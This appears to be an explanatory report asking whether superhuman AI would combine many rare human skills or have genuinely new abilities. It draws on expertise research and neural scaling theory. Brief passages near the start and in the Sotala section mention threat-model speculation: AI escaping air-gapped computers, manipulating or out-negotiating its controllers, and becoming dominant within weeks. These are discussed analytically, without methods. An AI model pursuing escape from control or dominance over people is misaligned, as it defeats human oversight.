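# Is superhuman AI capability many rare human skills combined, or a new kind of ability?

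## The argument and the two views it divides

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses people across nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it more concretely as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of that time or less.

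A bar like that specifies how much the system gets done, but not what its ability would consist of. Some people expect one fast machine with a very large number of skills, each of a kind that some person has or could acquire. Others expect it to have at least one ability that people lack entirely, just as chimpanzees lack whatever it takes to design an aircraft. The difference matters for forecasting because a survey of the most gifted people alive would give a fair idea of each of the system's abilities if the first group is right, but only a lower bound if the second is.

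### The dispute in 2025

*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a May 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, presents the disagreement as an exchange between speculators and sober people. The speculators imagine AI escaping from computers that have no network connection, or building nanomachines out of simple parts. The sober people answer that these things may be physically impossible, in which case being very smart would not help. The speculators reply that a chimpanzee at the top of a tree feels safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. They suggest that a superintelligence might have strategies as far outside human thinking as the helicopter is outside the chimpanzee's.

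The sober side has a decent answer to this. The step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain, because human imagination may be unlimited even though human intelligence is not. Anyone can tell a story about a starship, though nobody can build one. If something much smarter than people built one, people would be impressed but would still recognise it as something a smarter builder might make.

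Physics does not settle the question. Genewein and colleagues list limits that bind any intelligence, including the speed of light and the fact that many experiments can run only as fast as the physical processes they study. They add that little can be inferred from these limits about whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Alexander wrote the essay because o3, then OpenAI's latest model, had worked out where photographs were taken from scenes that seemed to hold no information, and he felt for the first time that he was the chimpanzee. He finished slightly calmer, since the model appeared to rely on vegetation, sky colour, water colour and rock type, which people can understand. A few days later, in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, he applied the comparison to a human whom readers had pointed out to him, Trevor Rainbolt. Rainbolt is a champion of GeoGuessr,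 the game of placing Street View photographs on a map, and in one video he seems to place a picture of nothing but blue sky. Alexander could not tell how selective the video was. But if the skill was anywhere near what it looked like, he wrote, then Rainbolt is as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp, which would mean that the gap already exists between humans.

That June a writer under the name Expertium made an argument out of the same man. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* appeared on 15 June 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk. Expertium was answering a commenter on Alexander's blog, who had said that intelligence is not magic and that superintelligent AI would therefore do nothing too weird. Expertium grants that no mind overrides the laws of physics, and replies that most people's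 bar for "magic" is so low that other people clear it. The post has five examples:

- Rainbolt, who has named Indonesia from blue sky, Jordan from pavement, and other countries from a photograph he saw for a tenth of a second.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison.
- Stephen Wiltshire, who flew over New York in a helicopter for twenty minutes and then made a nineteen-foot drawing of the city with the right number of floors and windows.
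- Magnus Carlsen, who has played chess blindfolded against ten people at once.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering, by telephone.

These examples are uneven, and readers of the post quickly pointed out weaknesses. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while Guzmán was in prison, and associates brought in suitcases of cash for the staff, so money and loyalty explain a good deal of his success. Rainbolt's famous clips are a selection of his best guesses. Strong chess players already keep a board in their heads to calculate ahead, so blindfold play is less of a separate gift than it looks. Bank robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to give up. I think most readers would agree that Wiltshire and Rainbolt, at least, still support the general point that people badly underrate what other people can do. But Expertium singles out Guzmán and Voss as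 the examples that matter most for keeping an AI under control, and in those two cases skill is hardest to separate from circumstance.

### How a machine comes to have a skill

Whether a machine could acquire abilities like these depends on how machines learn. A language model is a program that reads text and calculates what is likely to come next. It uses a neural network, which can be thought of here as a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Training means running the model on an example, measuring the error in its prediction, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Programmers don't write the rules for making predictions. The same procedure works on photographs and sound.

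Genewein and colleagues describe predicting human-made data as only the first stage of the current training recipe. Later stages often include reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. By 2026 these later stages had started to match and overtake the first in computing power. This shift matters because prediction pushes a model towards what people have written, while RL favours whatever scores well, including methods that no person ever wrote down.

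A narrow skill is competence at one kind of task that brings little competence at others. Carlsen's chess is a fair example. A perceptual skill is a narrow skill of judging something from sights, sounds, smells or other raw data, often without being able to explain how. Rainbolt, for example, has said he could never explain one of his guesses.

### The argument, step by step

Expertium supplies the examples and leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

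1. Some people have skills that astonish everyone else.
2. Each such skill is learnable from data, so a machine could acquire it.
3. One system can hold all of these skills at once.
4. Its owners can copy that system and run it faster than any person thinks.
5. So the whole would look like magic, although no single part of it lies beyond people.

A commenter under the post illustrated this by asking how powerful a character in a superhero story would become if he copied the abilities of every person he saw and could use any number of them in parallel. Another reader asked why anyone should expect an AI to have that power. The reply was that language models already show a weak form of it, with expert or at least above-average knowledge in a great many fields at once. This gives premise 3 some support, but it concerns knowledge more than skill, and knowing about negotiation is far from being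 able to negotiate as well as Chris Voss.

The best defence of premise 2 is a comment by Daniel Kang, which Alexander reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. Kang argues that o3's performance should have surprised nobody. Systems with enough data have beaten human experts since about 2016, when AlphaGo defeated a champion at the board game Go, and "enough" has ranged from ten thousand examples to billions. OpenAI had trained o3 with RL on a vast number of tasks whose answers a program can check. Kang concludes that o3 should therefore match specialised systems on every task that is easy to verify.

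That conclusion depends heavily on the words "easy to verify". A photograph has a true location, so a computer can check a million guesses overnight. Hostage negotiations are few and each is different, and nobody can rerun one to find out whether other words would have worked better. Simulated conversations might be a good enough substitute. Until someone shows that they are, premise 2 is solid for games and many perceptual skills but a conjecture for the skills that Expertium worries about most.

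Premise 4 is the least doubtful. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can be copied without loss, including its memory, so a copy starts with everything the original has learned. Even Rainbolt's best pupil, by contrast, has to learn to read road markings and utility poles from scratch.

The remaining step, to the conclusion, faces the objection that a few copied abilities would give their owner very little power. Even if every premise holds, the argument establishes only that skills of human kinds would be enough to produce effects that look like magic. It does not establish that a superhuman AI would have only such skills, and Expertium never claims this. The post ends by inviting readers to imagine how much further AI could go if natural intelligence gets this far, which treats the five people's abilities as a minimum for AI.

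### Two views, and Bostrom's three forms

The stronger claim, which this report calls the accumulation view, is that superhuman AI capability consists of very many skills of kinds that people have or could learn, held in one system that runs fast and in many copies. The new-ability view is that superhuman AI capability includes, or will include, at least one ability that no collection of human skills amounts to.

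The accumulation view is easier to refute than the new-ability view, because one clear case of a new ability would disprove it as stated. Defenders of the new-ability view can always point to the next system, however many cases are explained as combinations of human skills. Such explanations can still make their view look less likely, especially if many of them come from areas where its defenders expected to find new abilities.

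Common definitions of superintelligence tend to blur the two views. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, superintelligence could perform "intellectual feats that no human or even collection of humans can". This definition fits both views, though most readers will take it to mean a new kind of ability. Rainbolt, Carlsen and Voss would have to talk to each other to combine their skills, so one system with all those skills might manage something that the three of them could not, even if it had no skills beyond theirs.

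In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a finer distinction between three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises it. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster or better at the things people can do. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive capacity with people who lack it.

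The new-ability view depends on quality. The accumulation view needs only speed, numbers and breadth. Breadth is central to Expertium's argument, but Bostrom's scheme has no separate form for it. Speed and numbers alone might be enough. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They leave open whether enough quantity also produces qualitative leaps.

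Bostrom thought each of his three forms could eventually bring about the others, so they would differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can ultimately achieve. If he was right, the accumulation view could be true of one generation of machines and false of the next, because a fast collective with only human kinds of skill might design a successor with a new kind.

### Three tests for a new ability

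The dispute depends on the word "qualitatively", which the literature does little to define. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which mostly repeats the term. Surprise is not a reliable test either, because human skill like Rainbolt's also surprises many people. The three tests below are a working tool for making the word precise enough to check against evidence. They do not come from any party to the dispute.

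1. Does any person have the ability? Naming a country from its pavement looks superhuman until one meets Rainbolt.
2. Could a person learn it once shown? Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself, without human supervision. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and then did better on fresh positions of the same sort. Four players is a tiny sample, but it suggests that an idea can come from outside human chess and still be one that humans can pick up.
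3. Do known skills together explain it? A computer that turned twenty minutes of helicopter footage into an accurate drawing of New York would need perfect recall and ordinary perspective drawing, and nothing more exotic than that.

An ability counts in favour of the new-ability view only if the answer to all three questions is no. The first "no" is weak evidence, since it may only mean that nobody has tried. The second test needs a limit on time and equipment, because with enough of both paper and time a person could carry out any computation by hand. (Some thinkers infer from this that human understanding is universal.) "Learn" here therefore has to mean learn within a career and then use unaided.

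The third test is the easiest to abuse. A neural network does little besides multiply and add, so anyone who accepts arithmetic as a "known skill" can explain away any machine ability. The component skills must therefore be ones that people would recognise as parts of the task, and someone must be able to say how they fit together. Speed and copying do count as explanations, because the accumulation view includes them from the start.

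The tests also apply to abilities, not results. A later commenter on Expertium's post suggested that AI's solutions to unsolved mathematical problems, such as Erdős problems 205 and 1051, might be a reason to change one's mind. But a new proof doesn't by itself show a new kind of ability, because mathematicians produce new proofs every week with abilities that other mathematicians share. We would need to examine how the system found the proof.

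## How people acquire rare perceptual skills, and why each person has few

Psychologists have studied experts since the 1940s, and most of their findings make rare perceptual skills look less like mysterious gifts. An expert perceiver has usually stored a very large number of patterns and learned which features of a scene to check against them. This matters to the accumulation argument because, if the skills were mysterious gifts, we would have little reason to expect a machine to learn them from data.

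### Stored patterns and unnoticed cues

The best-known evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. According to *Chase and Simon*, Matuschak's notes on the follow-up research, masters could do this reliably and novices could not, but masters failed too when the pieces were placed at random. So the masters did not simply have better memories.

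To find what distinguishes chess masters, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, asked three players, from master to novice, to copy a position that stayed in view and to rebuild another from memory. They treated each new glance at the board, or long pause in recall, as the boundary between "chunks", groups of pieces that the player perceived as a unit. On their account, a master holds about as many items in mind as anyone else, but each item is a familiar group of pieces. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

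Three players is a very small sample, and the master was out of practice. The result for random boards is also less clear-cut than it first looked. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that experts keep some advantage even on those boards. Still, the main idea has held up well. Simon later summarized it as "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," a statement that Kahneman and Klein both endorse in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). A cue, meaning a feature of the data that carries information about the answer, calls up a memory that supplies the answer.

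Experts can use a cue without knowing what it is. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could identify babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers went through particular cases with them and compiled a list of the cues. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. New nurses now learn from that list.

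Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells a case from Klein's research. A fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house where they were hosing a kitchen fire, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The real fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He did not recognize his decision as skill and put it down to extrasensory perception. Interviewed later, he recalled that the fire had not reacted to water, that the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and that it was far too quiet for such heat.

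### One minute of instruction in chick sexing

Hatcheries that supply egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, to avoid wasting feed on birds that will never lay. Professional chick sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for roughly half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

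People kept chickens for centuries before Japanese researchers found a workable method for sexing chicks in the late 1920s. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* reports that when experts from Tokyo came to North America to teach the method, one sorted 1,400 chicks in an hour with 98% accuracy, while the best anyone in the United States had seen was about 400 an hour with 85% accuracy. Someone who applied the first of the three tests ("does any person have it?") in 1920 would have answered no, but would have been wrong to infer that people couldn't learn the skill.

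For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years, to find out what sexers see. They asked him to circle the critical spot on 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. The spot was a bead the size of a pinhead. They noticed that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females, and they wrote an instruction sheet that takes about a minute to read.

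People with no experience scored 60.5% on the pictures before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. A comparison group who took the test twice without the sheet fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72%. After reading the sheet, the novices also found more of the same pictures difficult as the professionals did. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

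The pictures used in the test favored the novices, so the result doesn't show that one minute of training can replace a career. A poultry scientist had chosen them in the 1940s to illustrate rare and difficult types. Professionals also normally squeeze the bead and watch it move, which is impossible with a photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on live birds.

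Accuracy in the eighties is also worth little in this trade. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer needed about 97% accuracy to break even. The professionals estimated that they had reached 95% in about two and a half months but had needed 3.3 years on average to reach their best. Much of the extra time went on rare types in which the simple contrast is hard to see. The sexers seem to have learned one rule that covers most chicks and fits on a sheet of paper, and then a long list of exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the exceptions would help people learn them faster, but they did not test one.

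### What pigeons can do

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to tell benign from malignant human breast tissue. A hungry pigeon saw an image of a stained tissue slice on a touchscreen and pecked one coloured button for benign or another for malignant. A correct peck earned a food pellet. At 144 trials a day, the birds' accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 85% in fifteen days. They then scored about as well on new slides (85%) as on familiar ones (87%), so they had learned something about the tissue and not just memorised the pictures.

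Pooling the birds' judgements helped too. Levenson and colleagues measured how well four birds separated the two kinds of slide, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85, and their combined votes scored 0.99. The birds had already trained on all of those images, so the result is weak evidence of how well pooled votes would work on slides from new patients.

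The pigeons failed to learn to tell malignant from benign masses in mammograms, which radiologists also find hard. They took weeks to make any progress on the training images, and one bird never got above chance. The others memorized those images, and no bird did better than chance on new ones. For the task at which the pigeons did succeed, a pathologist had picked fairly clear-cut examples.

Still, a pigeon has no concept of cancer, and nobody gave it instructions. A perceptual skill that medical trainees work hard to learn evidently doesn't require general intelligence, at least in its simpler forms. This makes it easier to believe that a machine could learn many such skills. It also makes a machine's success at any one of them poor evidence of broader intelligence.

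### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while Klein had long admired it. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

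Both papers draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. He listed livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, chess masters and photo interpreters among those who perform well, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly.

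Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts fail to develop skill for different reasons. A stockbroker lacks valid cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters have the same problem, and the experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An intelligence analyst mainly lacks feedback, since each case is different and the analyst may never find out who was right.

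Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. Confidence doesn't help to tell good intuitions from bad ones either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He learned from the statistics that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure of each one.

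Many of the professions in which experience doesn't reliably produce skill involve predicting what other people will do. Some people may be superb at persuasion, as Chris Voss seems to be, but the evidence that anyone becomes superb at it through experience is much weaker than it is for chess or chick sexing.

### Practice and endowment

Practice explains less of the difference between people than popular accounts of the "10,000-hour rule" suggest. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the research on deliberate practice, which is practice designed to improve performance. Deliberate practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between people in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and about 1% or less in the professions. As Sotala notes, practice mattered more in more predictable activities, which fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition. Talent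 doesn't explain all of the remaining variation, which also reflects starting age, quality of teaching and measurement error.

Face recognition is better evidence for inborn ability. In 2009 Richard Russell, Brad Duchaine and Ken Nakayama tested four people who said they almost never forgot a face. All four scored far above the ordinary range, though none had trained for it. A twin study the following year found that identical twins resemble each other in face recognition much more than fraternal twins do. Australian passport officers, who compare faces with photographs for a living, were on average no better at it than students, and their accuracy did not improve with years of service. But officers seldom learn that they have let an impostor through, so the second condition was not met, which may explain part of that result.

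Joy Milne, a retired nurse from Perth in Scotland, probably needed both innate ability and experience to recognise the smell of Parkinson's disease. She noticed a musky change in her husband's smell about a decade before doctors diagnosed him with the disease, and she recognised the smell again when she met other patients. Researchers in Edinburgh gave her T-shirts from six patients and six people without the disease. She picked out all six patients and one of the others, who received a diagnosis some months later. A test of twelve shirts would not have convinced many people by itself, but chemists at the University of Manchester later analysed sebum, the oily substance that skin secretes, and in 2019 reported several compounds whose levels differ in people with the disease.

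Milne's gift therefore seems to combine an unusually good sense of smell with a learned association. Few people can smell that well, but a machine could still acquire this kind of skill if someone connected it to the right instrument, such as a mass spectrometer, which a laboratory can buy, and gave it labelled samples.

Talent plays a subtler part in chess. Kahneman and Klein write that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own but could follow once someone led them through the idea. Under the three tests, an ability can therefore be nearly unique among people even if others could partly learn it once shown.

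### Why expertise does not spread, and what a lifetime holds

The patterns an expert learns are mostly useless outside the field they come from. Chess masters recall positions less well when they see the board in mirror image. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who had practised memorising digits for more than 200 hours. He went from repeating seven digits in a row to nearly eighty, but he could still repeat only about six letters.

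A person can be expert at some parts of a job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

Skills do transfer when they share a part. Sotala cites a study in which children who already played one musical instrument learned another faster, perhaps because they no longer had to think about reading the notes. But Carlson's fifty years of working with chicks would not have helped him read a mammogram.

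People therefore have to practice each rare skill more or less separately. A working life of forty years, with fifty forty-hour weeks a year, is 80,000 hours. If reaching the highest level in a skill takes between 5,000 and 10,000 hours (the usual estimate for a chess master is 10,000), a person has time to master 8 to 16 skills.

That range is a rough estimate. The chick sexers handled about a million birds a year at around 960 an hour, so their 3.3 years come to roughly 3,400 hours of sexing. If each skill took that long, a person could learn 23 in a lifetime. Someone who accepted 95% accuracy could learn hundreds. In practice nearly everyone learns far fewer than eight, because employers tend to pay for one skill at a time and unused skills fade.

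On these figures, people run out of time before they run out of kinds of skill to learn. No one has ever combined Carlson's eye, Milne's nose and Trevor Rainbolt's knowledge of the world's roads, although nothing about the skills seems to rule it out. A machine that could study many examples in parallel would escape the 80,000-hour limit without needing a new kind of ability.

### What Sotala infers about AI

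Sotala bases his case for superhuman AI on this literature. He divides expertise into a stock of learned patterns and the ability to run them forward as a mental simulation, and asks how far a machine could exceed people at each. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI might have a better kind of model than humans do, and argues that roughly human-like models would be enough for superhuman capability. This is very close to the accumulation view, yet he classifies the result as Bostrom's *quality* superintelligence, which shows how easily the two views can be confused.

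A machine could store more patterns and find ones that people have missed. Sotala points out that a field's regularity depends partly on who is looking. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorological theory gave forecasters usable cues, and other fields that defeat people today might open up in the same way. (In some fields people have since learned from cues that a neural network found first.)

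Mental simulation may leave even more room for improvement. Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps. Computer models handle thousands of variables, though combining very different models in one simulation would take much more computing power. Even a few extra factors might be enough to improve predictions. Klein describes a professor who predicted the course of Poland's market reforms fairly well from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less sophisticated experts could name only the first two and relied mostly on their political views. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did at 100 days.

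The need for feedback is the obvious obstacle, but Sotala replies that a learner can often get it from records. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then checking, and an AI could do the same with the huge archive of human conversation online. This answer is reasonable for predicting what people say next, but less convincing for persuasion, because nobody can rerun a recorded conversation, just as nobody can rerun a past hostage negotiation. Sotala concedes that an AI's simulation of people is only as good as its existing model of them, and that physics would probably need new experiments. He thinks mathematics and software security need far less contact with the world.

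Sotala also concedes that prediction has limits. Small measurement errors grow with time, and many kinds of forecast need exponentially more data for each step further ahead. Geopolitical forecasts are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and approach chance at three to five years. The best forecasters showed no ability to foresee events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they could predict some of what followed. Sotala therefore expects a superhuman AI to be more like a strong board game player, who cannot work out a win from the first move but handles each new position better than the opponent, than like a fictional mastermind whose single plan covers every contingency.

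He became more cautious as he revised the paper. In a 2016 draft, he wrote that the limits of prediction do little to constrain AI in practice, and that AI systems might become dominant within days or weeks. In the revised version, he claims only that nobody can rule out a rapid rise.

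## How one model can learn thousands of skills from data

A person learns rare skills one at a time and has time for only a dozen or so. A language model's basic training reduces a single score, the average error of its predictions, rather than teaching each skill separately. Researchers call this score the loss. It falls smoothly and predictably as models and datasets grow, yet particular abilities, such as adding long numbers, often seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that explains both patterns. It is the closest thing the accumulation view has to a mathematical model of how a machine could acquire thousands of skills.

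### From separate skills to a smooth curve

The theory assumes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. Michaud and colleagues call such a piece a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's packets of energy. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the theory assumes that usefulness declines along the list according to a power law, much as word frequencies do in English. If we number the quanta from the most to the least used, the share of predictions that depend on quantum number $k$ is

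$$p_k = c\,k^{-(a+1)}$$

where $a$ is a positive number and $c$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose a model has learned the first $n$ quanta. Its error is low on predictions that depend on one of these and high on the rest. In the simplest version, the low and high values are the same for every quantum. The reducible loss, meaning the part of the loss that further learning could remove, is then proportional to the share of predictions that depend on quanta the model still lacks:

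$$p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + \dots \;\approx\; \int_n^\infty c\,k^{-(a+1)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{c}{a}\,n^{-a}$$

So the reducible loss falls as $n^{-a}$. The model gains each quantum in a sudden step, but there are so many small steps that their total looks like a smooth curve.

The number of quanta a model learns depends on its size and its data. If each quantum takes up the same amount of room, a network twice as large can hold twice as many. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs at least $t$ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of $D$ predictions contains about $D\,p_k$ examples of quantum $k$, so the last quantum the model learns is the one with just $t$ examples:

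$$D\,c\,n^{-(a+1)} = t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{cD}{t}\right)^{1/(a+1)}$$

The number of skills therefore grows as $(D/t)^{1/(a+1)}$. It grows a little more slowly than the amount of data because each new skill is rarer than the one before.

### Why average scores hide rare skills

Michaud and colleagues estimated $a$ using Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. The loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083, after they excluded the largest model, which did not fit the trend. In the theory, this exponent equals $a$.

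Ten times as much data then gives about 8.4 times as many skills ($10^{1/1.083}$). But doubling the number of skills cuts the reducible loss by only about 6% (a factor of $2^{-0.083}$, or about 0.94), and 8.4 times as many skills cuts it by only 16%. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills and 8,500 times as much data.

A model could therefore gain a huge number of abilities while its average score barely moved. On these figures, the most common quantum helps with one prediction in 13, the 1,000th most common with one in 22,000, and the 1,000,000th with one in 40 million. Learning the last of these would change the loss too little to notice. But a skill that is rare in text can be important. Recognising an unusual poison from a list of symptoms might help with very few predictions and still save a life. The only way to find out whether a model has such a skill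 is to test for it.

The exact figures depend heavily on the exponent, and estimates of it vary. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that fits which ignore the irreducible part of the loss can understate exponents by more than half. Google DeepMind's fit for its Chinchilla models put the exponent for model size at about 0.34. With that value, ten times the data gives only 5.6 times as many skills, while doubling the number of skills cuts the reducible loss by 21%. But the millionth skill would then help with only one prediction in 390 million, so its effect on the average loss would be even harder to see. The theory also predicts how fast the loss should fall during a single training run. For Pythia, it predicts an exponent of 0.077, but the measured values are between 0.037 and 0.06, so the loss falls more slowly than predicted.

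The threshold $t$ limits what a larger network can do on its own. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to scarce data and points out that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills. A better design can help within that limit, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same theory to argue that a more expressive type of network learns more quanta from the same budget. But no design can extract a skill from data that contain no trace of it. Text contains almost nothing from which to learn Joy Milne's ability to smell Parkinson's disease, for example. The accumulation argument therefore needs the right data for each skill as well as a lot of data overall.

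### Testing the theory on invented skills and on real text

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task whose skills they had invented. The input was a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits identified one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to learn from examples which three of the remaining 100 digits mattered and determine whether those three contained an odd or an even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with $a = 0.4$. The networks were small, with a single layer of 10 to 500 artificial neurons, and the datasets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

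The error on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average error fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. The predicted exponents were less accurate. The loss fell during training with an exponent of about 0.45, faster than the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) later solved a simplified version of the problem exactly and derived the same exponents as the original theory. After being calibrated on a single skill, its equations also predicted when a small network with five skills to learn would acquire the later ones.

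These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but only on a task designed to consist of separate skills. Michaud and colleagues also measured the error of Pythia models on about ten million tokens (words or fragments of words) of real text. The error dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but at several sizes on most, which suggests that most predictions draw on several quanta. They call such predictions "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. This finding undermines the simple derivation above, which gives each prediction only one quantum. It also leaves open the possibility that models improve gradually and there are no discrete units. Michaud and colleagues describe discreteness as probably their riskiest assumption.

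They also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 predictions according to which of the network's numbers affected them. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes declined with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. However, the method has a margin of error of at least 0.2, and on the invented task it gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. The rough agreement for real text is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

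Better evidence came from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained models of up to 6 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) on real text, in more than 110 runs, and tracked the error on individual tokens. The error on a token typically stayed steady, then dropped fairly quickly and settled at a lower level. The error on the same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starting points, so the drops are unlikely to be noise. Models learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, and this spread of learning times was enough to reproduce the smooth overall curve. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster.

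This result supports the idea that many sudden gains add up to smooth progress. But Wang and colleagues fitted each token's history with a curve that has only one step, so they cannot rule out several smaller steps, as the Pythia data suggested. Their curves also track tokens rather than skills, and one skill may help predict thousands of tokens.

The smooth curve alone is not much evidence for quanta, because other mechanisms also produce it. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks to predict random walks among about 8,000 connected points. They chose the connections so that no power law governed how common each point or step was, and the loss still fell as a power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) likewise derives scaling laws without assuming any separately acquired skills. Evidence for quanta has to come from examining what models learn and when.

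### What decides which skill comes next

In the original theory, a skill's frequency alone determines when a network learns it. Later work suggests that the training method and the relations between skills also matter.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. They call this the Domino effect. It depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments to the network. The simplest rule makes adjustments in proportion to the strength of the signal, so a network learns a rare skill slowly. Many popular optimisers rescale the adjustments, so the common skill dominates the adjustments only until the network has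 learned it, and the rare skill then gets adjustments of nearly full size. In the simplified Domino model, each skill takes the same amount of time, so learning $n$ skills takes time proportional to $n$.

For a long list of skills, this correction makes a fairly small difference. With $a = 0.083$, a skill that is ten times rarer is about 8.4 times further down the list. In the Domino model, the network therefore learns it about 8.4 times later, compared with ten times later in the original theory. A better optimiser also can't make up for missing examples.

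The same paper's Geometry model raises a more serious problem for the idea that one system can hold all these skills. It represents each skill as a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and measures the network's level at that skill by how far training has moved it in that direction. If there are more skills than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so learning one skill can help or harm another. In simulations with ten dimensions and up to 100 skills, the network failed to learn some skills and became worse than chance at others. A larger network has room for more skills, but Liu and colleagues conjecture that today's language models are still too small for everything in their data. If skill frequencies fall in proportion to $1/k$, the Geometry model in simulation gives an exponent of about 0.34 for model size, which matches the Chinchilla fit, while the original theory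 gives zero.

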